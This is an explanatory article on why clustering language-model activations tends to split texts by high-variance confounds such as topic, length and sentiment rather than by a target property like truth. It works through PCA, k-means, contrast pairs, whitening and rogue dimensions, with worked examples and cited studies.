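# Confounds in clustering language-model activations: why sentiment, length and topic take over, and what contrast pairs remove

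## Activations, directions and clusters

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text at each stage of processing. Texts that resemble each other in some respect tend to produce similar activations, so researchers can study a model by collecting the activations of many texts and having an algorithm sort them into groups. This method, called clustering, does not require anyone to label beforehand which texts belong together.

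Any collection of texts can be sensibly grouped in many ways. Film reviews, for example, differ in length, genre and whether the critic liked the film. An algorithm that splits them into two groups returns only one of these divisions, and often not the one the researcher wanted. Understanding why this happens and how far it can be prevented is a practical problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The problem has drawn the most attention in research on which statements a model represents as true.

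### From a text to an activation

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. At each position, every layer adds two contributions to the vector already there:

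h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + feed-forward(i, l)

Here i is the position in the text and l is the layer. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the information already at position i. The running total h(i, l) is the activation at token i and layer l. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it is a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

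Comparing whole texts requires one vector per text, and analysts usually take the vector at the last token. In GPT-type models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. Analysts have more freedom in choosing the layer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the last layer by default but got better results from the middle of the network in two of their six models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used the layer at which one of their methods did best on a standard set of maths problems, a choice that requires labels for at least that set. Findings about "the model's activations" obtained in this way therefore describe only one layer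 and one token position.

### Feature directions and linear probes

Most attempts to interpret these vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a property of a text corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis holds for sentiment, the activations of favourable reviews lie further along some direction than those of hostile reviews. That direction, written as a vector u of length 1, is the feature direction for sentiment. The dot product u·x (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) gives the position of an activation x along u, which serves as a sentiment score.

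The idea that features correspond to directions goes back to word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of this idea, that every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, that some do. The strong version is false because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, since any counterexample can count as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, property and dataset.

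Whether a linear classifier can find a property in a model's activations can depend on exactly how the property is defined. In a small GPT model of the board game Othello, linear classifiers separated black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead used them to separate the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did have a direction for who owned each square, but it depended on whose turn it was rather than on color alone.

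The classifiers in that experiment are linear probes, a tool that Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The analyst collects activations, labels each text for the property of interest, and fits a weight vector θ and an offset b so that

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

comes out near 1 for texts that have the property and near 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network itself stays fixed throughout. In Alain and Bengio's networks the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, whereas for sentiment in language models the studies that Lee and colleagues review put the peak in the middle layers.

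High accuracy on new texts shows that a linear classifier can decode the property from that layer, but not that the model uses the property to produce its output. Testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes too. The same caution applies to anything found by clustering.

### PCA and k-means

Without labels, we have only the arrangement of the points. We can ask in which directions they spread most, or whether they form clusters.

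The usual measure of spread is variance. Project every activation onto a direction u and compute the average squared distance of the resulting numbers from their mean. If S is the covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, the variance along u works out as uᵀSu. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction that makes this as large as possible:

maximise uᵀSu subject to uᵀu = 1

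The length of u is fixed because lengthening it would otherwise increase the variance without limit. The u that maximizes the variance is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. To get two clusters from PCA, one subtracts the mean from every point and splits the points at zero along the first component. The two halves have no inherent labels because, as Jolliffe and Cadima note in *Principal component analysis* (2016), the sign of a component is arbitrary, so u and −u solve the problem equally well.

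Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the first for length and the second for sentiment. A long favourable review is at (3, 2), a long hostile one at (3, −2), a short favourable one at (−3, 2) and a short hostile one at (−3, −2). The variance is 9 along the length axis, 4 along the sentiment axis and 6.5 along the diagonal halfway between them. The first principal component is therefore the length axis, which accounts for 9/13, or about 69%, of the total variance. Splitting the reviews at zero on this axis separates the long ones from the short ones.

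The other workhorse, k-means, takes the number of groups k as given and assigns points to groups so as to

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(xᵢ)‖²

where m(xᵢ) is the mean of the group that contains xᵢ. In words, points should lie close to the centre of their own group. For the four reviews and k = 2, a split by length leaves each point 2 units from its centre, for a total of 4 × 2² = 16. A split by sentiment leaves each point 3 units away, for a total of 36. Length wins again.

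The standard algorithm alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points, until nothing changes. It can stop at a split that doesn't have the lowest total. If it starts with one centre at (0, 2) and the other at (0, −2), it stays with the sentiment split, because every point is already nearest to its own centre. Analysts guard against this by running the algorithm from many starting positions and keeping the result with the lowest total, which in this example means discarding the sentiment split.

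Neither formula depends on what the analyst hopes to find. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example from palaeontology, with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from one fissure in South Wales, possibly from more than one species of early mammal. The first component was overall size, which accounted for 78.8% of the variance. A compact group of teeth, probably from a single species, stood out along the second component, an aspect of shape that accounted for 16.7%. Splitting the sample in two along the first component would have separated large teeth from small ones.

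### Why anyone sorts without labels

A probe with labels is much more direct than clustering, but one reason to work without labels is exploration. A researcher may not know which distinctions a model draws, and clustering can reveal one that nobody had thought to label. Dasgupta and Ng (2014) make this case for document collections in general in *Which Clustering Do You Want?*, arguing that the leading divisions of a collection can reveal dimensions that its owner was unaware of.

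The other motive is that good labels may not exist. Burns and colleagues wanted to recover answers to yes-no questions from a model's activations. People can label the easy questions, but they mislabel the ones they get wrong, and a probe fitted to those labels may track what a person would say instead of what is true. Canavan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models take on work that people cannot reliably check. A method that uses no labels cannot pick up errors from them, but it also has no labels to guide it toward truth, so Burns and colleagues had to narrow the search by other means, mainly contrast pairs (the same question with opposite answers attached).

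Their approach also assumes that a probe trained with labels would succeed. This requires the model to be able to judge the statement and to do so while processing the text. It is unclear when both conditions hold. Even when they do, an unlabelled method must still find the model's judgement rather than some other property.

### Target property, confound and salience

The target property is the one the researcher wants the analysis to find. A confound is any other property that the clustering may find instead. Whether a property is a target or a confound depends on the researcher's goal. Sentiment, for example, is a confound for someone who wants to sort reviews by genre.

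Statisticians use "confound" more narrowly, for a variable that is correlated with both a supposed cause and its effect and so makes the two look linked. For example, if smokers drink more coffee, coffee drinkers will have more heart disease even if coffee is harmless, and smoking is the confound. In clustering, a confound is any feature that can determine the split instead of the target, even if the two are uncorrelated. In one dataset that Canavan and colleagues use, which consists of public political statements, a statement's political stance is uncorrelated with its accuracy, but the clusters can still split by stance. Balancing a sample so that true statements come equally from left and right would remove a statistical confound, but it would not prevent this kind of split.

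How strongly a property affects the clusters depends on its salience, meaning the variance of the activations along its feature direction in a given sample. In the four-review example, length has a salience of 9 and sentiment a salience of 4. Salience depends on the dataset as well as the model. A model may represent sentiment well, but in a collection of only rave reviews, sentiment hardly varies, so its salience is close to zero.

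Variance is also a poor guide to how much a property matters to the network. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned two yes-no classifications of the same inputs, one easy and one hard, and got both right on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. Along the top principal components, the activations clustered cleanly by the easy property, with no clear trace of the hard one. This was a toy network trained on artificial data, but they report similar biases in transformers, the architecture used in today's language models.

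(The literature is looser with the word. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call a concept salient when the model connects it with the task as described. They generated pairs of poems of which only one mentioned the sun, declared that one the better poem, and asked a Llama model only which poem was better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. The model presumably represents whether a poem mentions the sun; it had no reason to treat that as the mark of quality.)

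Suppose a researcher has 2,000 reviews of horror films, comedies and dramas, some three lines long and others three pages. She records the last-token activation of each review at a middle layer and runs k-means with k = 2, hoping to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. Sentiment is her target, and length and genre are confounds because k-means could split the reviews by either of them instead.

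It is hard to guess in advance which property will dominate a clustering, even with a much simpler representation than activations. Dasgupta and Ng clustered 2,000 film reviews using word counts. Their method, spectral clustering, uses the similarities between documents to produce a series of possible divisions, the most prominent first. The first division matched sentiment with 70.9% accuracy, where chance would give 50%, and its negative side featured words such as "worst", "stupid" and "waste". Dasgupta and Ng had thought plot would probably dominate, since reviewers spend most of their words on it. The next divisions looked more like genre, with "aliens" and "planet" against "romantic" and "school", then "disney" and "animated" against "killer" and "police". When they clustered the reviews using the top five divisions together, accuracy on sentiment fell to 58.9%.

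In other collections, the leading division matched sentiment less often, only 50.8% of the time for electronics reviews and 58.9% for book reviews. But when five human judges read the characteristic words of each division of the book reviews, they all identified a lower-ranked one as sentiment, and a split along that dimension matched sentiment 69.5% of the time.

The clustering depended as much on how the reviews were represented as on the reviews themselves. Dasgupta and Ng removed the most frequent 1.5% of words before counting. With those words left in, the leading division of the same film reviews matched sentiment only 54.3% of the time. Activations encode far more about a text than its word counts do, so when activations are clustered, more divisions compete with the intended one.

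## Why clusters follow the property that varies most

PCA and k-means tend to divide activations by whichever property accounts for the most variance. We can check this by hand on a small invented dataset, which also shows that the result depends little on how well the activations encode the target property.

### Five properties on five axes

Suppose each text is a yes-no question with an answer attached, such as "Is Lima the capital of Peru? Yes". The texts differ in topic (geography or cooking), answer label ("Yes" or "No"), length (short or long), sentiment (cheerful or gloomy wording) and truth, which here means whether the attached answer is correct. Truth is the target. Each property takes the value +1 or −1 and has its own axis, perpendicular to the others:

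x = (5 × topic, 4 × label, 3 × length, 2 × sentiment, 1 × truth)

There are 32 texts, one for each combination of values, so each property is evenly balanced and independent of the others. A coordinate that is always +5 or −5 therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of 5² = 25. The other variances are calculated the same way, and the total is 55.

| Property | Variance | Share of total | Average squared error after a split by this property |
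|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 25 | 45.5% | 30 |
| Answer label | 16 | 29.1% | 39 |
| Length | 9 | 16.4% | 46 |
| Sentiment | 4 | 7.3% | 51 |
| Truth | 1 | 1.8% | 54 |

The variance along any direction u of length 1 is 25u₁² + 16u₂² + 9u₃² + 4u₄² + u₅². The squares of u's entries sum to 1, so this is a weighted average of the five variances and cannot exceed the largest, 25, which it reaches along the topic axis. PCA therefore returns that axis. Splitting at zero puts geography on one side and cooking on the other, with eight correct and eight incorrect answers on each side, so the clusters separate correct from incorrect answers no better than chance.

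A scatter plot of the first two components would not separate correct from incorrect answers either. It would show four dots, one for each combination of topic and label, and each dot would contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Truth is the fifth component, which an analyst would usually discard as noise.

### Why k-means gives the same answer

K-means works with distances to group centres and never looks for a direction, so it might seem less tied to variance. It isn't. With all 32 texts in one group, the average squared distance to the centre is 55. Splitting them in two lowers this figure by

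reduction = p₁p₂‖m₁ − m₂‖²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the texts in each group and m₁ and m₂ are the group means. This is the between-cluster variance, the variance that would remain if every text moved to the mean of its group. The total is fixed, so making the groups as tight as possible is the same as making the between-cluster variance as large as possible.

Let v be the direction from one group mean to the other. The between-cluster variance lies entirely along v. It is only part of the texts' variance along v, because the texts also spread out within each group, and the variance along v cannot exceed the largest variance along any direction. Hence

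reduction ≤ variance along v ≤ largest variance along any direction = 25

A split by topic puts the means at +5 and −5 on the topic axis, for a reduction of ½ × ½ × 10² = 25. This is the maximum possible, and none of the other two billion or so ways to divide 32 texts in two reaches it. A split by truth gives a reduction of ½ × ½ × 2² = 1. Using more clusters barely helps. Even with 16, the best division puts one correct and one incorrect answer in each cluster.

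Ding and He proved a general version of this link in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (2004). They showed that if texts could belong partly to a group, the principal components would solve the k-means problem exactly.

PCA and k-means can disagree when a property is graded. Suppose topic followed a bell curve, still with a variance of 25. Cutting a bell curve in half captures only 2/π of its variance, or about 64%, so a split by topic would reduce the error by 15.9. A split by answer label would reduce it by 16, so k-means would split by label, while PCA would still return topic. A k-means split captures more of a property's variance when its values fall into two clumps. This generally helps yes-no properties, but truth has far too little variance here to benefit.

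Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for training a classifier, also tends toward high-variance directions. Introduced by Burns and colleagues, it fits a probe without labels to pairs of opposite answers. The training objective rewards consistency (the two probabilities sum to one) and confidence (they lie near 0 or 1). For a probe direction of fixed length, confident outputs require activations that project far from zero, so the confidence term pulls the probe toward high-variance directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested this on film reviews with Llama 2 7B. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component (1 would mean the same direction), while probes trained on consistency alone had almost no overlap with the leading components. The confidence-only probes were also more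 accurate, at 81% against 60%. Schouten and Bloem attribute this to the pairs being built to differ in the target, which often makes the target one of the leading components. If another property varies more than the target, the confidence term can pull the probe toward that property instead.

### Easy to read, but not salient

Truth accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the example, but a probe trained with labels can still separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly. A weight of 10 on the truth axis and 0 on the others gives a probability of about 0.99995 for every correct answer and 0.00005 for every incorrect one. Training with labels can remove the influence of irrelevant axes and increase that of the relevant one, whereas PCA and k-means use the distances as they are.

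A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes are compared with their scatter along the same axis. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. Correct and incorrect answers are still 2 units apart, or eight standard deviations, so the probe misclassifies about 3 texts in 100,000. Raising the size of topic from 5 to 500 leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged but reduces truth's share of the variance to about 0.0004%.

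In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) took film reviews with a sentiment label attached and added one of two irrelevant words to each text. Using Mistral 7B's activations, a probe trained on labelled examples could tell whether the attached sentiment label was correct with 94% accuracy. A split along the direction of greatest variance in the differences between paired texts reached only 51%, because the irrelevant word caused more variation than the correctness of the label.

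So a clustering that fails to recover a property is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Where some labels exist, fitting a probe to them is a quick way to find out whether the property is missing or is present but varies less than others.

### What the model uses, and what the researcher wants

Suppose the next layer of the network in the example reads only the truth coordinate and outputs "correct" or "incorrect" according to its sign. Setting truth to zero in every activation would make the output useless, while doing the same to topic would change nothing. But the covariance matrix is the same whichever coordinate the next layer reads, so no clustering of these activations can show which one matters.

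The small network described earlier, with one easy and one hard classification, is a real example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). Given 32 binary inputs, the network had to output the value of one of them (the easy task) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard task). When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of the layer before the output, the network still got every answer right on the easy task, but its accuracy on the hard task was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

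A further test showed that the network used both properties. Adding or subtracting the average activation difference between a property's two values flipped the network's answer on that property's task without changing its answer on the other task. Answers on the hard task flipped after a smaller shift because its two classes lay closer together.

In these experiments, the order of learning partly explained why one property took up more variance than another that the network used just as much. Properties learned first took up more variance, and training the hard task first narrowed the gap without closing it. The variance of the easy property also kept growing long after the network had learned it. In transformers trained to output facts about sentences, the number of possible answers mattered too. Near the output, the identity of a noun took up more variance than whether it was singular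 or plural, and sentiment, with three values, took up more than tense, with two. This suggests that topic, which can take many values, would have an advantage over truth, which takes two, though these were small models trained on artificial sentences. Easier properties did not always take up more variance. On images of coloured shapes, one kind of vision network was biased towards colour, the easiest property to learn, and another towards shape, the hardest.

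The clusters don't depend on the researcher's purpose, so someone who wanted to sort the 32 texts by topic would get the same two clusters and report 100% accuracy.

### Changing the sample changes the winner

Salience depends on the sample, so a researcher can alter it without changing the model. If all the texts in the example are about geography, topic no longer varies and the total variance drops from 55 to 30. The answer label now accounts for the largest share, 16 of the 30, and both PCA and k-means separate "Yes" from "No". If the sample also contains only "Yes" answers, length has the largest share, 9 of the remaining 14. Truth has the largest share only when length and sentiment are fixed too.

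Partly fixing a property reduces its variance, but a few stray texts can still determine the clusters if the model represents the property strongly. If a share q of the texts is about cooking and the rest about geography, the variance of topic is 100q(1 − q). This falls to 16, the variance of the answer label, when one text in five is about cooking. It falls to the variance of truth only when about one text in a hundred is about cooking.

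This approach also requires the researcher to know which properties to hold fixed. Topic and length are easy to measure, but a property that nobody has thought of keeps its full variance in the sample.

A clustering that fails to find truth can also score well if truth correlates with topic in the sample. Suppose 80% of the geography answers are correct but only 20% of the cooking answers are. The first component tilts about 7 degrees toward truth, but the split still separates only geography from cooking. It agrees with truth 80% of the time, and would agree 50% of the time on a sample without this correlation.

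### Rescaling and whitening

If confounds determine the clusters because the data varies more along their axes, an obvious remedy is to equalise the variance along every axis. The simplest way is standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, each property has its own coordinate, so standardising gives all five a variance of 1.

Real feature directions usually spread over many coordinates, and then standardising may achieve nothing. For example, if we rotate only topic and truth by 45 degrees, each coordinate contains an equal mixture of the two and has a variance of (25 + 1)/2 = 13. Dividing both coordinates by √13 scales them equally, so topic still has 25 times the variance of truth.

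Whitening deals with this by rotating the data onto the principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Every direction u then has a variance of 1, however the features lay beforehand, so PCA has no basis for choosing one over another. For k-means, a split can now reduce the error by at most 1, and five splits reach that maximum: topic, label, length, sentiment and truth. Whitening therefore removes the confounds' advantage without giving truth one, and the chance that k-means splits on truth rises from zero to one in five.

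The odds are much worse with thousands of dimensions, most of which hold minor variations that whitening inflates to full size. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, as with the researcher's 2,000 reviews and activations of 4,096 numbers, whitening places every text at the same distance from every other. Every split into two clusters then reduces the error by the same amount, so the clustering is arbitrary. Keeping only the leading components before whitening avoids this, but it again selects what to keep by variance, and in the example, keeping the top four would delete truth.

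A researcher could instead delete the leading components. Deleting four would leave only truth, but deleting three would leave sentiment as the property that varies most, and deleting five would leave nothing. The right number depends on where the target property ranks, which the researcher doesn't know.

### Rogue dimensions

Standardising does help when the excess variance sits in a single coordinate, and language models often have coordinates like that. The word vectors used before transformers gave each word one fixed list of numbers, and they had a milder version of the problem. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that these vectors shared a large common component, and that about 10 of 300 directions dominated what remained. The top two largely reflected how common a word was. Removing the mean and the top two or three directions often made the vectors cluster better by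 meaning. On one set of concepts, the share placed in the right category rose from 72% to 82% for word2vec vectors but stayed at 87% for GloVe vectors.

In transformers the concentration can be far more extreme. Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in four models, each with activations of 768 numbers, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarities between tokens in the later layers. Deleting a single coordinate from XLNet's last layer changed the similarities so much that the new ones explained under 3% of the variation in the old ones, even though that coordinate mattered little for the model's predictions. In all four models, the rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both.

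Timkey and van Schijndel measured cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin, and reached similar conclusions for ordinary distance. PCA and k-means respond only to differences between points, so a coordinate that equals 180 for every token has no effect on them, although it pushes all cosine similarities toward 1. A coordinate becomes a problem for these methods when its value varies across tokens.

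Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether massive activations vary much. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these huge values as confined to a single token position and largely unchanging across inputs, whereas *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) counts them among the high-variance coordinates. Both can be right, because the variance depends on which tokens are sampled. Suppose a coordinate is 8,000 at the first token of each text and near zero everywhere else. It hardly varies across a sample of last tokens. If the sample is drawn from all positions and one token in twenty is a first token, the variance is about 3 million, and the first principal component separates first tokens from the rest.

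A few very large coordinates may have dominated the variance in some of the models surveyed in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which collected activations at words throughout sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a very small number of components accounted for 95% of the variance. These layers also had outlier coordinates, which reached about 8,000 in one Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama 3 model whose variance was not concentrated in this way. Linear probes trained on labels still identified grammatical form, such as singular or plural, with roughly 90–100% accuracy in English at every depth.

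Even if you take only last tokens, a collection could still split by whether each text ends with a full stop. This could happen if rogue dimensions respond to full stops, as they did in the older models.

A single coordinate can also distort a comparison that seems to be about meaning. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed a negation direction for each of four languages by subtracting the average activation of affirmative sentences from that of their negated versions. In the 4B and 12B versions of Google's Gemma 3, one coordinate made up 84–93% of the direction's squared length. This squared length is the ‖m₁ − m₂‖² in the k-means formula, so most of what k-means could gain by separating negated from affirmative sentences would come from that coordinate. The coordinate also made the four languages' negation directions look nearly identical.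 Removing it lowered their average cosine similarity from 0.96 to about 0.65.

The coordinate had almost nothing to do with negation. Nguyen and colleagues added the difference to activations during translation to make the model insert a "not", or subtracted it to make the model remove one. Zeroing the coordinate in the added vector changed the success rate by half a percentage point or less on average. They found no comparable coordinate in the Qwen and Llama models they tested, although Li and Subramani had found extreme ones in an earlier generation of Qwen. An analyst therefore has to check each model, layer and token position separately, for example by listing the coordinates with the largest variance before clustering.

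Deleting such a coordinate from the analyst's copy of the activations doesn't affect the model, but removing the huge values while the model runs can reduce its quality. Timkey and van Schijndel got their best word-similarity results from standardising, which brought the models' similarities closer to human judgements in nearly every layer. Subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had especially high variance, and removing the top seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Standardising reduces the influence of a rogue coordinate, but a confound spread over many coordinates can remain as dominant as before, as the rotated example shows.

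## What has been found to dominate: sentiment, length, topic and wording

The ranking in the 32-text example, with topic first and truth last, is an assumption. Evidence about the order in real models is patchy. Researchers have studied sentiment closely inside GPT-type models, but mostly with texts written to differ in sentiment. Measurements of length come mainly from embeddings, the vectors that specialised models produce to represent a whole text for search or comparison. The most detailed account of what unlabelled clusters contain covers single words rather than whole texts.

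### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, searched for a sentiment direction in several families of open models, mainly GPT-2 and Pythia. They filled two gaps in a one-line film review template with favourable words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or hostile ones ("horrible", "hated"). They ran k-means with k = 2 on the activations at the adjective and took the line between the two cluster centres as the sentiment direction. Sixty adjectives, half of them favourable, were enough to find this direction. A linear probe trained with labels gave almost the same direction, as did distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping two texts' positions along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

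The direction also picked up sentiment in text unlike film reviews, such as the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. In ordinary web text, it matched GPT-4's sentiment labels over 90% of the time for the 0.1% of tokens at either end of the scale in GPT-2 small. The activations depended on context as well as the word itself. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" started on the negative side and moved to the positive side after a few layers.

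Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model uses the sentiment direction by pairing texts of opposite sentiment and replacing one text's position along that direction with the other's, leaving the rest of its activations unchanged. The table shows how often this reversed Pythia 1.4B's prediction.

| How they found the direction | Template reviews | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, no labels | 72.7% | 14.8% |
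| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage here because it selects its direction for this effect. The unlabelled direction did well on the template and much less well on real phrases, but it still easily beat a random direction.

To remove sentiment in a second test, the researchers fixed every activation's position along the DAS direction at its average, at all tokens and layers. On one-sentence reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Doing the same with random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, fixing the DAS direction lowered accuracy to 57%.

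Much of this information is stored at punctuation marks. Removing sentiment only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model seems to collect a clause's sentiment at the punctuation mark that ends it. The activation at a final full stop may therefore contain sentiment even when the last few words are neutral.

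Tigges and colleagues describe sentiment as a hidden variable in the process that produces text. A reviewer who hated a film will keep choosing hostile words, so a model that detects the tone early can better predict many later words. This could plausibly explain why training produces a sentiment direction, but the experiments tested only how trained models use it.

These experiments also do not show how much sentiment varies in an ordinary collection of texts. The template reviews differed in little except whether their words were favourable, so k-means had little else to group them by. In web text, neutral words filled the middle of the sentiment scale. Sentiment probably determines the clusters more often in film reviews than in encyclopaedia entries, but the experiments did not test this.

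### Length

The most direct test of length compares the same texts cut to different lengths. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They embedded every version with three encoders, which are models that read a text in both directions at once instead of predicting the next word.

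With DeBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. BGE and mpnet are encoders trained to compare texts. The similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE and stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet.

Whatever all texts share does not affect PCA or k-means, but text length also changed where the texts lay relative to one another. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean and rescaled the DeBERTa vectors to unit length, the average similarity was 0.337 among the ten-word versions, 0.026 among the 40-word versions and 0.321 among the 150-word versions. For unit vectors, the average similarity within a large group is roughly the squared length of the group's mean, so the shortest and longest versions each lay, as a group, well away from the centre.

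Length can determine a split through the middle of the data only if the texts' average position shifts with length, as it did with DeBERTa. Longer texts could also become more alike without their average position changing. If long texts bunch around the overall mean and short ones scatter on all sides, a split through the middle puts short and long texts in both halves.

The leading components of the mean-subtracted DeBERTa vectors also followed length. Across months, the first component's contribution to overall similarity correlated with comment length at 0.84, and the contribution of the next four correlated at 0.83. These figures describe monthly averages, so they don't measure how much of the variance between individual comments comes from length.

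Comment length had already affected one of Liu's earlier results. That study of two political forums found that comments by right-leaning users became more alike after late 2022, relative to the previous trend, while those by left-leaning users changed much less. But right-leaning users' comments had also shortened, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, before levelling off. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and month, which removed all information about topic, author and date. The scrambled data still reproduced 81% of the difference between left- and right-leaning users.

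Researchers disagree about the mechanism. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated texts 100 times to lengthen them without adding content. With MiniLM, a small encoder they had trained to match short questions with the same meaning, this raised the similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" from 0.06 to 0.42.

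The proposed explanation is based on attention, which computes each token's new vector as a weighted average over the tokens in the text, with weights that sum to 1. Repeating the text adds copies of every word but not of the special marker at the beginning. Suppose the marker and a topical word each have a raw weight of 4, and the other words have 2 in total. The topical word then gets 40% of the attention and the other words 20%. With 100 copies of the text, the raw weights are 4 for the marker, 400 for the topical word and 200 for the other words, so the topical word gets 66% of the attention and the others 33%. Topical words gain the most, so every token's vector moves toward them, and the effect builds up from layer to layer.

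This derivation ignores word order, and it does more to explain why tokens within one text become alike than why two different texts do. The effect also depends on training, since repetition made texts less similar in MiniLM before its question-matching training.

According to Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, the main cause is changing content within a text, not length. Many encoders average (or "pool") their token vectors into one vector, and Gao and colleagues treat a text's embedding as an average of its sentences' vectors. Define the distance between two vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity. If a text has k sentences, each with a vector of length 1, and the average distance between two of them is C_pair, then the average distance from a sentence to the embedding of the whole text is

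C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × C_pair)

For ten sentences with an average distance of 0.4, the formula gives 1 − √0.64 = 0.2. If all the sentences have the same vector, it gives zero, however many there are. A text that covers many subjects gets a vector that is close to none of them, and averages over different mixtures of subjects move toward a common centre. Real encoders process the whole text together, so the formula is an approximation. Gao and colleagues checked it by joining sets of ten sentences from scientific papers. The more the sentences differed from one another, the further they lay from the embedding of the joined text, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

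The behavior of search models fits this account. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared a single sentence containing the evidence for a query with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. The models scored the sentence alone higher.

Changes in content can't fully explain the effect of length, because repeating a question 100 times raised the similarity in Xiao and colleagues' test without adding any content. Liu and Shu's experiment doesn't separate the two, because shortening a comment also removes content. The cause matters less when clustering a real collection, since longer texts usually contain more content anyway.

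Length does not strongly affect every embedding. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts with one embedding model and found no coordinate or principal component that correlated strongly with length.

There is little direct evidence that length dominates clusters of last-token activations in GPT-type models. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, recovered the length of a finished response from the activation at its last token, even in shallow layers. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) identified individual units linked to output length and changed the length of the model's text by scaling them. These models therefore represent length and appear to use it when generating text. But this does not show that length is salient, and neither experiment clustered whole texts by their activations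 and compared the result with length. A set of three-line and three-page reviews would plausibly split by length, but that example is hypothetical.

### Wording and topic

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered about 210,000 words from news articles, using each word's activation in the context of its sentence. BERT is an encoder with 12 layers. For each layer, they merged smaller groups step by step into 1,000 clusters while keeping the variance within groups low, which k-means also tries to do. Annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and could identify what the words had in common in 243.

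Many of the clusters were very specific. One contained decimal numbers for percentages, and its nearest neighbour contained decimal numbers for sums of money. Others contained places in Germany, hyphenated adjectives, or superlatives ending in "est". Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 last-layer clusters with standard categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words shared a category. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23%, and first position in a sentence matched 3.5%.

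The basis of the clusters changed with depth. Before the first layer, shared strings of letters were the most prominent basis, but their importance fell steadily with depth. Grouping by suffix peaked in the lower-middle layers, while grouping by part of speech and sentence structure became common in the middle and upper layers. Groupings by dictionary meaning, such as words for family relations, were most common in the lower layers. Few clusters were based on position at the start of a sentence until the last layers.

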